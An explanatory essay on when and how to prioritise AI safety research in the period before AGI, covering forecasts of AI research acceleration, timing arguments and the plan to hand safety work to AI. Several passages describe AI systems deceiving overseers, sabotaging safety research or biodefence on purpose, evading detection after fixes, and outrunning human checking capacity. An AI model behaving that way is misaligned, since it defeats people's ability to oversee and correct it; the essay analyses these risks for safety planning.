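# Prioritising AI safety research in the final stretch toward AGI, and its competition with capability research for compute and staff

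## What the final stretch is and what safety research needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are trying to build it, and their technical staff do two broad kinds of research. Capability research makes AI models more able, which includes training stronger ones. Safety research makes models less likely to cause serious harm or escape human oversight. Many researchers expect AI systems to take over most of this research shortly before AGI arrives, and expect progress to speed up sharply then. That prospect has started an argument about how much of a company's effort in that short period should go to safety, and what other work should shrink to make room for it.

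A typical capability task is to make training code run faster, so that the same chips yield a stronger model. A typical safety task is to find out whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a problem that Anthropic describes giving to its own AI in *When AI builds itself*. People will be in the weaker model's position if AI comes to know more than they do.

Both tasks use compute, or computing capacity, which companies measure in chips, chip-hours or money. So does inference, which means running a model after training. A company uses compute for inference when a customer asks a chatbot to summarise a contract, or when one of its own engineers leaves an AI agent (a model that works through a task of many steps by itself) to look for a bug overnight.

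### Two milestones

The final stretch is the period from when AI automates most AI research to when it outperforms top experts at nearly everything. It is also called crunch time, the endgame or the takeoff period. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, uses two milestones that can mark the period's start and end.

The final stretch begins with the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) set this threshold at the point where the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The final stretch ends with Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. AGI should arrive no later than that, since matching skilled people is a lower bar than beating the best of them.

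Coding is only part of AI research, so an Automated Coder would not be enough to run a laboratory. Somebody would still have to decide which experiments to run and what the results mean. The forecasters therefore track an intermediate milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. A company reaches it, roughly, when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

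The length of the whole stretch is very uncertain. In a worked example, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* assumes a year and a half from Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI at full speed.

### Why the stretch could be short

The final stretch may be short because a stronger model helps its makers build the next one sooner, and the next model helps them more. One of Anthropic's routine tests gives a sense of the pace. The company gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about three times. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of four times.

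Speeding up one task by 52 times does not speed up AI progress by anything like that much. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, worked through the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Overall capability depends on "effective compute", which is a product:

effective compute = training compute × compute multipliers

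A compute multiplier is an improvement in method that gets more out of the same chips. If training compute and compute multipliers have been growing equally fast, then doubling their combined growth rate while training compute keeps its old pace requires the multipliers to grow three times as fast as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for other splits and for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it.

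Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute matter about equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each, so speeding up discovery two to three times with fixed compute takes four to nine times as much labour. Finding good ideas faster also uses them up faster, which raises the labour requirement further. Cotra's very uncertain estimate is that doubling the overall pace of progress requires a tenfold speed-up of researchers. Anthropic staff, asked informally, estimated their own speed-up at about twelve times.

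By the same calculation, the feedback could be weak if AI labour grows too slowly to make up for both the shortage of compute for experiments and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports that some economic models predict fast enough growth to fit many years of progress at the current rate into months. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely, but concedes that more data and compute may not produce the judgement of a great researcher, and that chips or electricity may run short. The philosopher Toby Ord has separate reasons to doubt that the final stretch will be rapid.

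### The two claims in dispute

Some argue that safety research should take priority in the final stretch. The AI Futures Project argues that time late in this period is more valuable than time early in it, because going too fast is more dangerous then and the available AI systems are capable enough to help with safety work. On this view, a month with a near-expert AI, before developers have built its successor, is worth much more than a month with a weaker one. The argument is less persuasive to anyone who thinks that the important problems take years of patient work or that AI cannot do this kind of research reliably.

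The other claim is that safety researchers will get what they need in this period only if other work loses something. They need compute. Some lines of safety research use a great deal of it in advance, for experiments, and others use it for as long as a model runs, for example to have AI monitor other AI more thoroughly. They also need to work with frontier code and algorithms. The AI Futures Project worries that if companies had to publish all their safety work, they would keep these out of it, making the work less relevant. Finally, they need people who can choose problems and judge results, which Anthropic still counts as a human advantage in research.

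Capability teams want all of this too. A company can buy more chips over time, but in any given month its supply is fixed, and each hour on a chip goes to a paying customer, capability research or safety research. Automating research doesn't remove the conflict. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. That is surely right, but somebody still has to decide which of the two jobs the system does.

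### How near the period is in December 2026

The best outside evidence comes from METR. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that Anthropic invited METR staff to examine its internal data. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews and reviewed benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, and records of how Anthropic's staff use AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

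METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The published measurement behind this estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On that index, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including every developer's models lowers the figure to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

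METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. It thinks causes other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025, when the pace first picked up.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help rival developers. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers can dispute the twofold figure because they can see the index, but they mostly have to take the 80 percent figure on trust.

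It is also the most disputed number. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) raises an economist-style objection, which distinguishes training compute, which METR examined and set aside, from the compute that researchers use for experiments. When a company's researchers get more done, it has good reason to buy them more experiments. Tadepalli borrows a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Under this formula, tripling the rate of software progress takes about 7.4 times the labour if research compute stays fixed, and about 4.2 times if it doubles. After accounting for the likely growth in research compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. On this account, the acceleration is still real, but more of it comes from chips, so it matters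 more who gets them in the final stretch.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this situation, which the company crosses when capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who had no part in METR's investigation, thinks its findings show that Anthropic has already met it. The *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by METR staff, agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low, and found it plausible that those models had already passed the company's early-warning threshold.

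OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, unaided, 46 percent of the real research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March (*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, 2026). Success varied widely by task. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference software, which serves models to users (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). An Automated Coder would be unlikely to fail that often, so on this evidence OpenAI had not reached the first milestone in October. The doubling in seven months suggests that it may not be far off. OpenAI says it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its staff still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

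Forecasts moved much earlier during 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update changed little. Then METR published its report, and within a week Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) were all forecasting in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Until then, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had put the odds of it arriving before 2029 at only 50 percent. They now put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

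Lifland and colleagues start from METR's numbers, which they convert into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI alone. In August, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4 percent chance of an effect that large by November. When adjusted to fit this figure, the model gives a median date of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Simpler extrapolations, such as those based on how much faster staff say they work or on the share of tasks Anthropic has automated, mostly give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of these methods use data from the same company, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that the staff's estimates may be too high.

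The last step, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts in every field, has the weakest support. METR studied how much AI speeds up AI research at one company, but Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that this is no evidence about the last step. Progress there may depend on collecting data in areas outside AI research, and better AI researchers might not help much with that. Other forecasters have shortened their timelines anyway. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months and wants a pause. The evidence that the final stretch is about to begin is much stronger than the evidence about how long it will last.

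## When an hour of safety research is worth most

Anyone who plans safety research has to decide how much to do now and how much to leave for the final stretch. If an hour of work in that period will be worth several times as much as an hour today, it makes sense to save money and people for it. But some research may be impossible to hurry, and if so, a field that saved everything for the end would not have time to finish it.

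Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) set out the general considerations long before the final stretch looked close. The paper is about existential risk in general, meaning threats that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, but its main example is AI.

### Reasons to wait and reasons to start

Other things being equal, an hour of work on a threat is worth more the later it comes, because the further off a threat is, the less people can tell about its form, its likelihood and the best way to tackle it. Ord calls this problem nearsightedness. He imagines someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. She may later learn that AI was not the biggest risk, that she worked on the wrong part of it, that mainstream AI researchers would have solved her problem anyway, or that policy work would have done more good.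 Nobody could blame her for failing to foresee this, but she would have achieved more by waiting until she knew more.

Some kinds of work, however, are more valuable the earlier people do them. One is course setting, which means checking whether a field is heading in the wrong direction and correcting it. If a movement is training specialists in one particular risk when it should be training generalists, each year of delay makes the mistake worse. Another is self-improvement, meaning any lasting gain in ability that takes little upkeep. A student who gets a degree at 22 has longer to use it than one who gets it at 50, and an organisation likewise benefits for longer if it becomes more efficient or less likely to collapse early on.

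Starting early also gives resources more time to grow. Money invested in the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruiting can increase the available labour much faster for a while, because recruits recruit others. Ord thinks an hour of early recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of work later. This growth levels off once the people most likely to join have joined, and a movement that expands too fast may lose its values or fall apart.

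He finds it quite plausible that research on a specific problem has less than a tenth of the expected value now that it would have later, because it could easily address the wrong risk, use the wrong approach, or take far more effort than it would with tools that don't exist yet. He also finds it quite plausible that an early hour spent on growth or course setting produces ten times as much value. If he is comparing both with the same later hour, an early hour spent on growth or course setting is worth a hundred times as much as one spent on a specific problem. These numbers are guesses with no calculation behind them, but even a much smaller gap would matter.

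Ord sees a place for some early research on specific problems. Researchers may need it to find out whether a risk is credible, to make the subject academically respectable, or to keep a movement from becoming too abstract to attract anyone. In each case he values the research mainly for its effect on course setting, self-improvement or growth.

How far this advice still applies depends on how much time is left. In a 2014 survey, experts gave a median date of 2040 for an even chance of roughly human-level AI, and the most prominent AI researchers among them said 2050, so Ord was planning for 25 to 35 years. His *Broad Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2038 for transformative AI, meaning AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the pace of science and technology. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) estimates that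 effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with close ties to AI safety, has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. At 25 percent, a community would grow about fifteenfold by 2038 but only by a little over half in two years. So if the short forecasts are right, it is late to start investing in growth. Nearsightedness is also a weaker reason to delay research now that researchers can study early forms of the systems that worry them.

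### Work that people cannot hurry

Ord's remaining reason to start early is serial depth, the number of research steps that have to be done one after another. Builders cannot put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many workers they have. If a safety problem similarly needs a long series of discoveries, each depending on the last, adding researchers near the end helps less and less.

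Suppose a safety problem takes 24 months to solve, in six successive steps of four months each, and the final stretch lasts 18 months, the length used in the AI Futures Project's worked example. A team that starts on the first day of the stretch will be halfway through the fifth step when the stretch ends. Adding researchers would make no difference, because each step needs the result of the one before. To finish in time, the team would have to start six months before the stretch begins.

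The weak point of this argument is its assumption that a step still takes four months when AI does much of the work. Suppose AI works ten times as fast as people but can speed up only part of each step, because the rest is spent waiting for long experiments or getting people to agree on what a result means. If AI can speed up three of the four months, a step takes 1.3 months and the whole problem takes under eight. If it can speed up only one month, a step takes 3.1 months and the whole problem takes 18.6, so the team just misses the deadline. Serial depth is therefore a strong reason to start early only if a large part of each step is work that AI cannot speed up.

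As long as people do some of the thinking, AI can't speed up every part of safety research. In *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, Toby Ord pointed out that researchers who work four times as fast with AI still sleep only once a day. Many scientists had their breakthroughs on waking up or on holiday, and AI doesn't make those come sooner. Researchers also learn less from a task when they hand it to AI. Ord expects AI to accelerate capability research more than governance research or alignment research (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend).

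Still, serial depth is the factor Ord was "least certain of" in 2014. The business examples he knew had a time scale of a couple of years at most. He could not say how early the research had to start, or whether the gain would make up for the risk of working on the wrong problem. A couple of years hardly mattered with AGI decades away, but it matters a great deal if the final stretch is shorter than that.

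### Saving effort for the endgame

In *"Endgame safety" for AGI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) argues that people draw the wrong lessons from the importance of late work. He defines endgame safety as the work that people could not or did not do in advance, and must do just before, or even after, someone builds AGI algorithms that could get irreversibly out of control. Some of this work is unavoidable. Until the code exists, engineers cannot check what happens if any given line of an AGI's source code contains a bug, or if a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory.

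Byrnes argues that the importance of endgame work is no reason for developers to bring the endgame forward. It will come anyway, he says, and bringing it forward by some number of years is like putting every safety researcher into hibernation for those years. It would be strictly better to let them work through those years and then through the endgame, and he lists plenty of open problems they could work on now. He applies the same reasoning to his own conversations. When colleagues ask how he thinks AGI will work, so that they can make it safer, he declines to answer because a correct answer might speed up its arrival. He says they can use the answer when somebody else publishes it, and do something else until then.

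A commenter objected that hardly anyone believes the crude version of this argument, and Byrnes discussed a better one at greater length, that the endgame matters most and will go better if it comes sooner, so it should come sooner. Its defenders worry about a computing overhang, a stock of chips so large that whoever discovers how to build AGI can immediately run it on a huge scale. An earlier endgame would leave less time for the stock to build up, so the transition to AGI might be more gradual. Byrnes thinks the overhang already exists. He also doubts that anyone can predict which obstacles to AGI, or to making it safe, will be overcome first.

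Another commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that an earlier endgame would involve fewer careless developers. At the time, perhaps three companies had the most powerful models: OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Since Anthropic was largely focused on safety, about a third of automated research might go to safety if the endgame began immediately. Two years later, two more big companies and three startups might have equally powerful models and care much less about safety, which would reduce the safety share to about an eighth. The commenter acknowledged assuming, above all, that AI short of AGI can do useful safety research and be trusted to do it. The estimates also assume that every developer has the same resources and that all of Anthropic's go to safety research. Even if the share did fall that far, two more years would give human researchers time for work that they could not compress into the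 endgame, so the argument is weakest for problems with the most steps that must be done in order.

Byrnes also argues against saving today's resources for researchers in the endgame. He agrees that they will know more about how AGI works and will have early versions to test, but says they will be desperately short of time, because someone less careful will probably deploy AGI if they don't. Hiring a hundred times as many people will not make most work go a hundred times as fast. Conceptual research seems especially likely to take years, and persuading a field to accept a counterintuitive result can take years more. He thinks evolution and plate tectonics were accepted only after some of their opponents had died.

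A company also can't hire without limit at short notice, because it would soon be taking on people who know less or need long training. Today's research is therefore valuable partly because it produces people whom companies can hire later. An early safety finding can also influence which kind of AI companies build. If researchers learn in the endgame that the whole approach is unsafe, they will have no time to start again with another. They may also see a failure clearly and still not know how to fix it. Byrnes gives the example of a deceptive model whose developers apply a fix that only makes it better at not getting caught.

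Byrnes's points about hiring and persuasion hold up well, since AI does little to shorten the time experts take to change their minds. His point that supporting tools and infrastructure take a long time to build and debug is weaker than it was in 2023, because AI has automated coding further than any other part of research. Byrnes himself thinks it obvious that some safety work should happen now and some has to wait, but it is difficult to say which work belongs in which group.

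### Research that needs frontier models

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic argues that a good deal of safety research has to wait for powerful models, and gives this as a major reason for the company's existence. Many of its most serious worries might arise only in systems near human level, and it is hard to make progress on a problem that no available model has. Some safety methods work only on large models, including Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles using AI feedback, and debate, in which models argue against each other so that a judge can assess their claims. Researchers also have to learn how methods change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of it will probably have to come from those models.

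Anthropic thinks that people who reason without running experiments can easily fix on problems that never arise and miss big ones that do, which supports what Ord wrote about nearsightedness. A commenter on Byrnes's essay made a similar point while agreeing with him that alignment depends mainly on a series of insights. The commenter wrote that alignment research would eventually have stalled if machine learning had stayed at its 2007 level for fifty years, but thought the field was still very far from running out of things to do with the models it had.

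Safety researchers' need for frontier models is a reason to build them sooner only because of competition. If other companies push ahead regardless, safety researchers without comparable models fall behind. Without that pressure, researchers could study the same models two years later, and they would learn more if each generation stayed at the frontier for longer. Anthropic admits that working at the frontier involves a difficult trade-off, since research done for safety might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. In notes on Anthropic's document, Andy Matuschak found it unpersuasive because it does not discuss the enormous incentives that founders, funders and employees have to accelerate, or how other companies would react to Anthropic's actions. Without that discussion, a reader cannot tell whether the company's presence at the frontier improves safety more than it harms it.

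Some research also needs frontier models but doesn't have to wait for the final stretch. *The Checklist: What Succeeding at AI Safety Will Involve*, an essay from inside Anthropic, closely ties the company's safety work to its access to frontier technology, but places most of that work in the period before transformative AI. Today's frontier models are good enough for many experiments that were impossible in 2023. Only research on abilities that no model has yet needs to wait.

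### Whether AI adds to human research or multiplies it

Suppose that AI will do most safety research in the end. Whether human research now still matters depends on how the two combine, and Gietelink Oldenziel (2025), in *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, describes two possibilities. In the additive model, making AI safe takes a certain amount of research and it does not matter who does it:

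total research = human research + AI research

In the multiplicative model, people become managers of AI researchers, and progress depends on how well they can direct the work and judge the results:

total research = human understanding × AI research

The difference is large when AI does most of the work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people have contributed 10 units by the final stretch and AI contributes 1,000. Doubling that earlier human work would raise the additive total by only about 1 percent, from 1,010 to 1,020, but it would double the multiplicative total.

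Under the additive model, today's direct research matters little, and people would do better to work on getting useful research out of future AI safely. Gietelink Oldenziel thinks this is a key motive for several popular research agendas. He sees a similar assumption in most campaigns for a pause, since nobody expects a pause to last forever and the extra time is worth most if research will go faster later. Under the multiplicative model, understanding gained now might be worth ten times as much in the final stretch before AGI. This model also favours ambitious ideas that the next generation of AI is unlikely to make obsolete.

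Under the multiplicative model, research is a form of what Ord calls self-improvement, which is worth most when it comes early. When a reader suggested that current research could be seen as a way of training researchers, Gietelink Oldenziel agreed, though he thinks the findings matter too. Nearsightedness is still a problem, because researchers may become experts in the wrong problem, and that expertise will be of little use however much AI labour there is to direct.

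Commenters replying to Gietelink Oldenziel disagree about how long human judgement will limit progress. One expects the shortage of expert supervisors to pass quickly and would rather improve oversight, for example by reading a model's written reasoning or monitoring its internal activity, because this would let companies use stronger models at the same risk of catastrophe and would help with everyone's research at once. Another objected that nobody can measure that risk, since experts' estimates of doom range from 0.0001 to 99 percent. The first commenter answered that it would be enough for a safety team to find two deployment plans equally worrying. That standard is usable, but it relies on the safety team's judgement, so human understanding still matters.

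Another reply described language models as useful only when the writer almost knew the answer already, because the models tend to offer several convincing wrong answers first. One person's experience with 2025 models is thin evidence. But Anthropic still counts choosing problems and judging results as human strengths, so the multiplicative model seems closer to the truth for now. That will change if AI learns to judge safety research reliably without help.

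One commenter on the two models offered a way to plan without settling the matter, and it is the most practical answer to what work belongs before the final stretch. The commenter said people should first work on the oversight needed to use AI researchers safely. They should also work on problems that AI will be slow to speed up, such as policy and very conceptual questions, and on problems that a few years of hard work could turn into ones that AI can speed up.

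### Recognising the final stretch in time

Saving effort for the final stretch works only if somebody notices that it has begun. The same applies to the plan Wiblin discussed with Ajeya Cotra, in which companies redirect AI labour to safety during crunch time. Ord, whom Wiblin interviewed for 80,000 Hours, doubts that there will be much warning. He thinks the uncertainty about dates is "very unlikely to be resolved until the events are upon us", when it will be too late for anything but hasty reactions. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers can see plainly from the valley but enter so gradually that they cannot say when they did, and he thinks it is already getting a bit misty.

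Current measurements do not establish when AGI will arrive. AI systems go from failing a benchmark to scoring nearly perfectly, people write a harder one, and nobody knows whether one more or ten more will follow before AGI. METR tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person, and that length has grown exponentially. But as Ord told 80,000 Hours, nobody knows what length corresponds to AGI, so even a perfect extrapolation gives no date. He could not rule out that transformative AI already existed in secret, although he thought it unlikely.

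Expert opinion on when AGI will arrive is also an unreliable guide because it changes quickly. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls making a video about why many experts expected AGI later than they had a year before. By the time he published it, opinion was already shifting back toward earlier dates.

The start of the final stretch should be easier to spot than the arrival of transformative AI, which was Ord's main concern. A leading company's managers ought to know when they have an Automated Coder. METR's report on Anthropic, published after Ord's interview, also shows that evaluators with enough access can measure an acceleration. But that acceleration began in late 2025, about a year before METR reported it, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. If outsiders took that long to confirm the start of the final stretch, two-thirds of an 18-month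 stretch would already be over. Any plan that relies on recognising the start in time therefore depends heavily on what companies notice and disclose.

Ord recommends planning for a wide range of dates. His 80 percent interval for transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years, and he puts the chance of its arrival within five years at about one in five. A project that takes five years to produce results thus loses about 20 percent of its expected value, but it is still the better choice if it would otherwise do ten times as much good as the alternative. One of his examples in the interview with 80,000 Hours is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's attempt to find a different approach to alignment with stronger guarantees. This work may come too late, but if governments become willing to delay superintelligence, they will find it easier to agree on a delay when there is a credible safer approach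 to wait for, and that requires someone to have started work on it years earlier.

In his reply to *Broad Timelines*, which Wiblin read out in the same interview, Ryan Greenblatt gives a 25 percent chance that AI fully automates AI research within two and a half years and a 50 percent chance within five. On those figures, a five-year project might lose half its value, but a tenfold advantage would easily make up for that and would disappear only if the chance of being too late reached 90 percent. Greenblatt's better argument is that work aimed at an early arrival of AGI does more good per hour, because fewer people are doing it, the danger is greater, and it is easier to make concrete plans for a world like today's. He also expects most of this work to remain useful if AGI comes later. Ord agreed with nearly all of this, but not that it applies to everyone, since someone on the way to a senior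 government post by 2035 may do best to carry on.

Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, leans towards Greenblatt and suggests planning for roughly the 30th percentile of one's forecast, a date with a 30 percent chance of being too late. Delaney thinks people at frontier AI companies should focus on even earlier dates, and high-school students on later ones. Forethought similarly thinks that, for reducing the risk of an AI takeover, researchers who can start now have most influence if AI research becomes fully automated fairly soon. Funders have more influence if that takes closer to ten years, because they then have time to build organisations and might be able to hire AI workers for an extended period. If full automation comes by the end of 2027, Forethought expects that the safety community will have been unable to spend most of its resources well, and that there will be little time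 to use human-level AI labour before superintelligence arrives.

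## The plan to use AI labour for safety in a short window

If AI does most of the research in the final stretch, it could do most of the safety research too, and the leading companies are counting on this. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), described their plan in an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in October 2025. Once AI has automated AI research, a company would move as much of that labour as it can from building stronger AI to making the next generation safe and protecting society from it. Cotra sees some version of this plan in the public safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, though some are vaguer than others about when the switch would happen.

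Many people who worry about AI think the plan to use AI labour for safety sounds crazy, because it relies on the source of the problem to solve it. Cotra thinks the basic principle is sound. Cars made drive-by shootings possible, but the police have cars too, and computers help defenders as well as hackers. She is more worried about time, because she thinks that by default it might take only about 12 months to get from automated AI research to a superintelligence that nobody can control.

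Her forecast of when this would begin is already out of date. In the interview, she expected AI to beat the best experts at any remote computer task in the early 2030s. By March 2026 she had written that she had underestimated AI capabilities, according to the introduction to *It's Crunch Time*, The Cognitive Revolution's rebroadcast of the interview. Her guess about the window's length is separate and could still be right.

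### What the AI labour would do

One job is alignment. AI systems would help make themselves honest and steerable, then do the same for the generation they help build, and so on. A mistake early in the chain could therefore affect every later generation.

The other jobs concern society's defences. AI could find security holes in power grids and weapons systems early enough for operators to patch them before an attack. It could also speed up the detection of new pathogens, the development of treatments and, if robots are good enough by then, the manufacture of protective equipment. Cotra also hopes it could help people reach agreement, for example by searching for policies that most of them would like.

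AI may not be very good at some of these jobs when they need doing. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that AI was already helping her friends in machine learning far more than it helped her with grant decisions. She expects AI to be best at work where success is quick to recognise. A coding model can learn from whether its program ran, while a model that writes plans for year-long projects mostly learns whether readers liked them. Her remedy is for developers to use AI's ability to do AI research, the one skill it is sure to have in this period, to train models that are better at biodefence or moral philosophy.

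Some work has to start before the final stretch because it takes a long time however capable the AI is. 80,000 Hours lists examples from Cotra, including stockpiles of protective equipment, vaccine factories and systems for detecting pathogens. Ideas also take years to become familiar. If diplomats first hear of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI progress when the final stretch begins, they are unlikely to agree on one in time. Governments also need to start using AI themselves, or regulators will be far slower than the companies they regulate.

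The plan depends on four premises:

- AI becomes useful for safety research before it is too dangerous to use.
- People can trust its work or check it.
- The window is long enough for the work to matter.
- Companies actually redirect the labour.

The plan depends on four premises and fails if any one of them is false. If, for illustration, each has an 80 percent chance of being true given that the others hold, the chance that all four are true is about 41 percent.

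### Whether AI helps before it is too dangerous

Cotra told 80,000 Hours about an unlucky order of events in which AI becomes brilliant at AI research but stays poor at everything else, including safety research. A company would then know that it had perhaps six months left but have no AI that could help. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, objected that an AI with such narrow skills would not be very dangerous. Cotra replied that it might still find, almost by blind search, a new training method that quickly led to a general superintelligence.

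She also gave a reason to expect a better outcome. Much safety research closely resembles other machine-learning research, so an AI that can do one should be able to do much of the other.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this directly at Anthropic. They chose ten kinds of model misbehaviour that already had public benchmarks, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief) and falling for jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful).

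For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train a small open model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agents shared their results and code before trying again. The agents were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model. The evaluator also disqualified any method that made the small model significantly worse at general knowledge, maths or following instructions.

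The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of this share across three to five benchmarks. Suppose a method closes 40 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 5 percent on a third. The ordinary average is 28 percent, but the geometric mean is 20 percent, and it falls to zero if the third benchmark does not improve at all. An agent therefore gains little by improving results on one benchmark and neglecting the others. This precaution was sensible because when Chen and colleagues let agents work on a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

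For all ten failures, the agents' best method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and were paid $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour. The human ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

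Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The human researchers had one attempt and could not revise it after seeing a result. The agents' winning method was the best of about 150 scored attempts, and because the scores were noisy, its top score was partly luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and improved the score, but a second attempt might have changed that.

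Chen and colleagues ran 30 searches that began with one of the researchers' ideas and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. All 60 searches had the survey of earlier research, however. When Chen and colleagues removed it in a single run on sycophancy, the score fell from 29.4 to 20.7 percent. Of the methods that agents proposed for sycophancy, 98 percent used the same basic approach, which built on published work. The agents seem not to have needed a human supervisor's idea, but they still relied on what people had already discovered. This fits the multiplicative model of AI-assisted research, in which AI labour is worth more when people understand the problem better.

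A smaller experiment came closer to what companies would do in the final stretch, when each model will have to help align a more capable successor. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, raised the early model's score on an alignment audit to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released model after Anthropic's full training. The audit covered only the ten failures, and nobody checked whether the gains would survive further training on other tasks.

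AI was already useful for some safety research in the summer of 2026, when METR staff still agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low. The premise that AI becomes useful before it is too dangerous looks true for this kind of work, but it is less certain for problems that have no benchmark.

### Whether people can trust or check the work

An AI might do safety research badly on purpose. Wiblin suggested that this makes alignment the worst job to give an AI that might be working against its developers, and that other defensive work would be easier to delegate. Cotra disagreed, in a part of the interview that appears in The Cognitive Revolution's transcript. She argued that an AI that might later want to threaten people with a bioweapon has a reason to do biodefence badly too. It also has a reason to sabotage tools that help people think clearly, because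 those people might notice that it is misaligned.

She does not assume that the first AIs to do research will be trustworthy, so developers would have to find a way to rely on their work. She argues that checking everything would slow the research down, but checking too little may give the AI the power to take over. Suppose that each result takes two hours to check and that a company has 100 people who can each spend six hours a day on it. They can check 300 results a day, which is only 1% of the total if AI produces 30,000.

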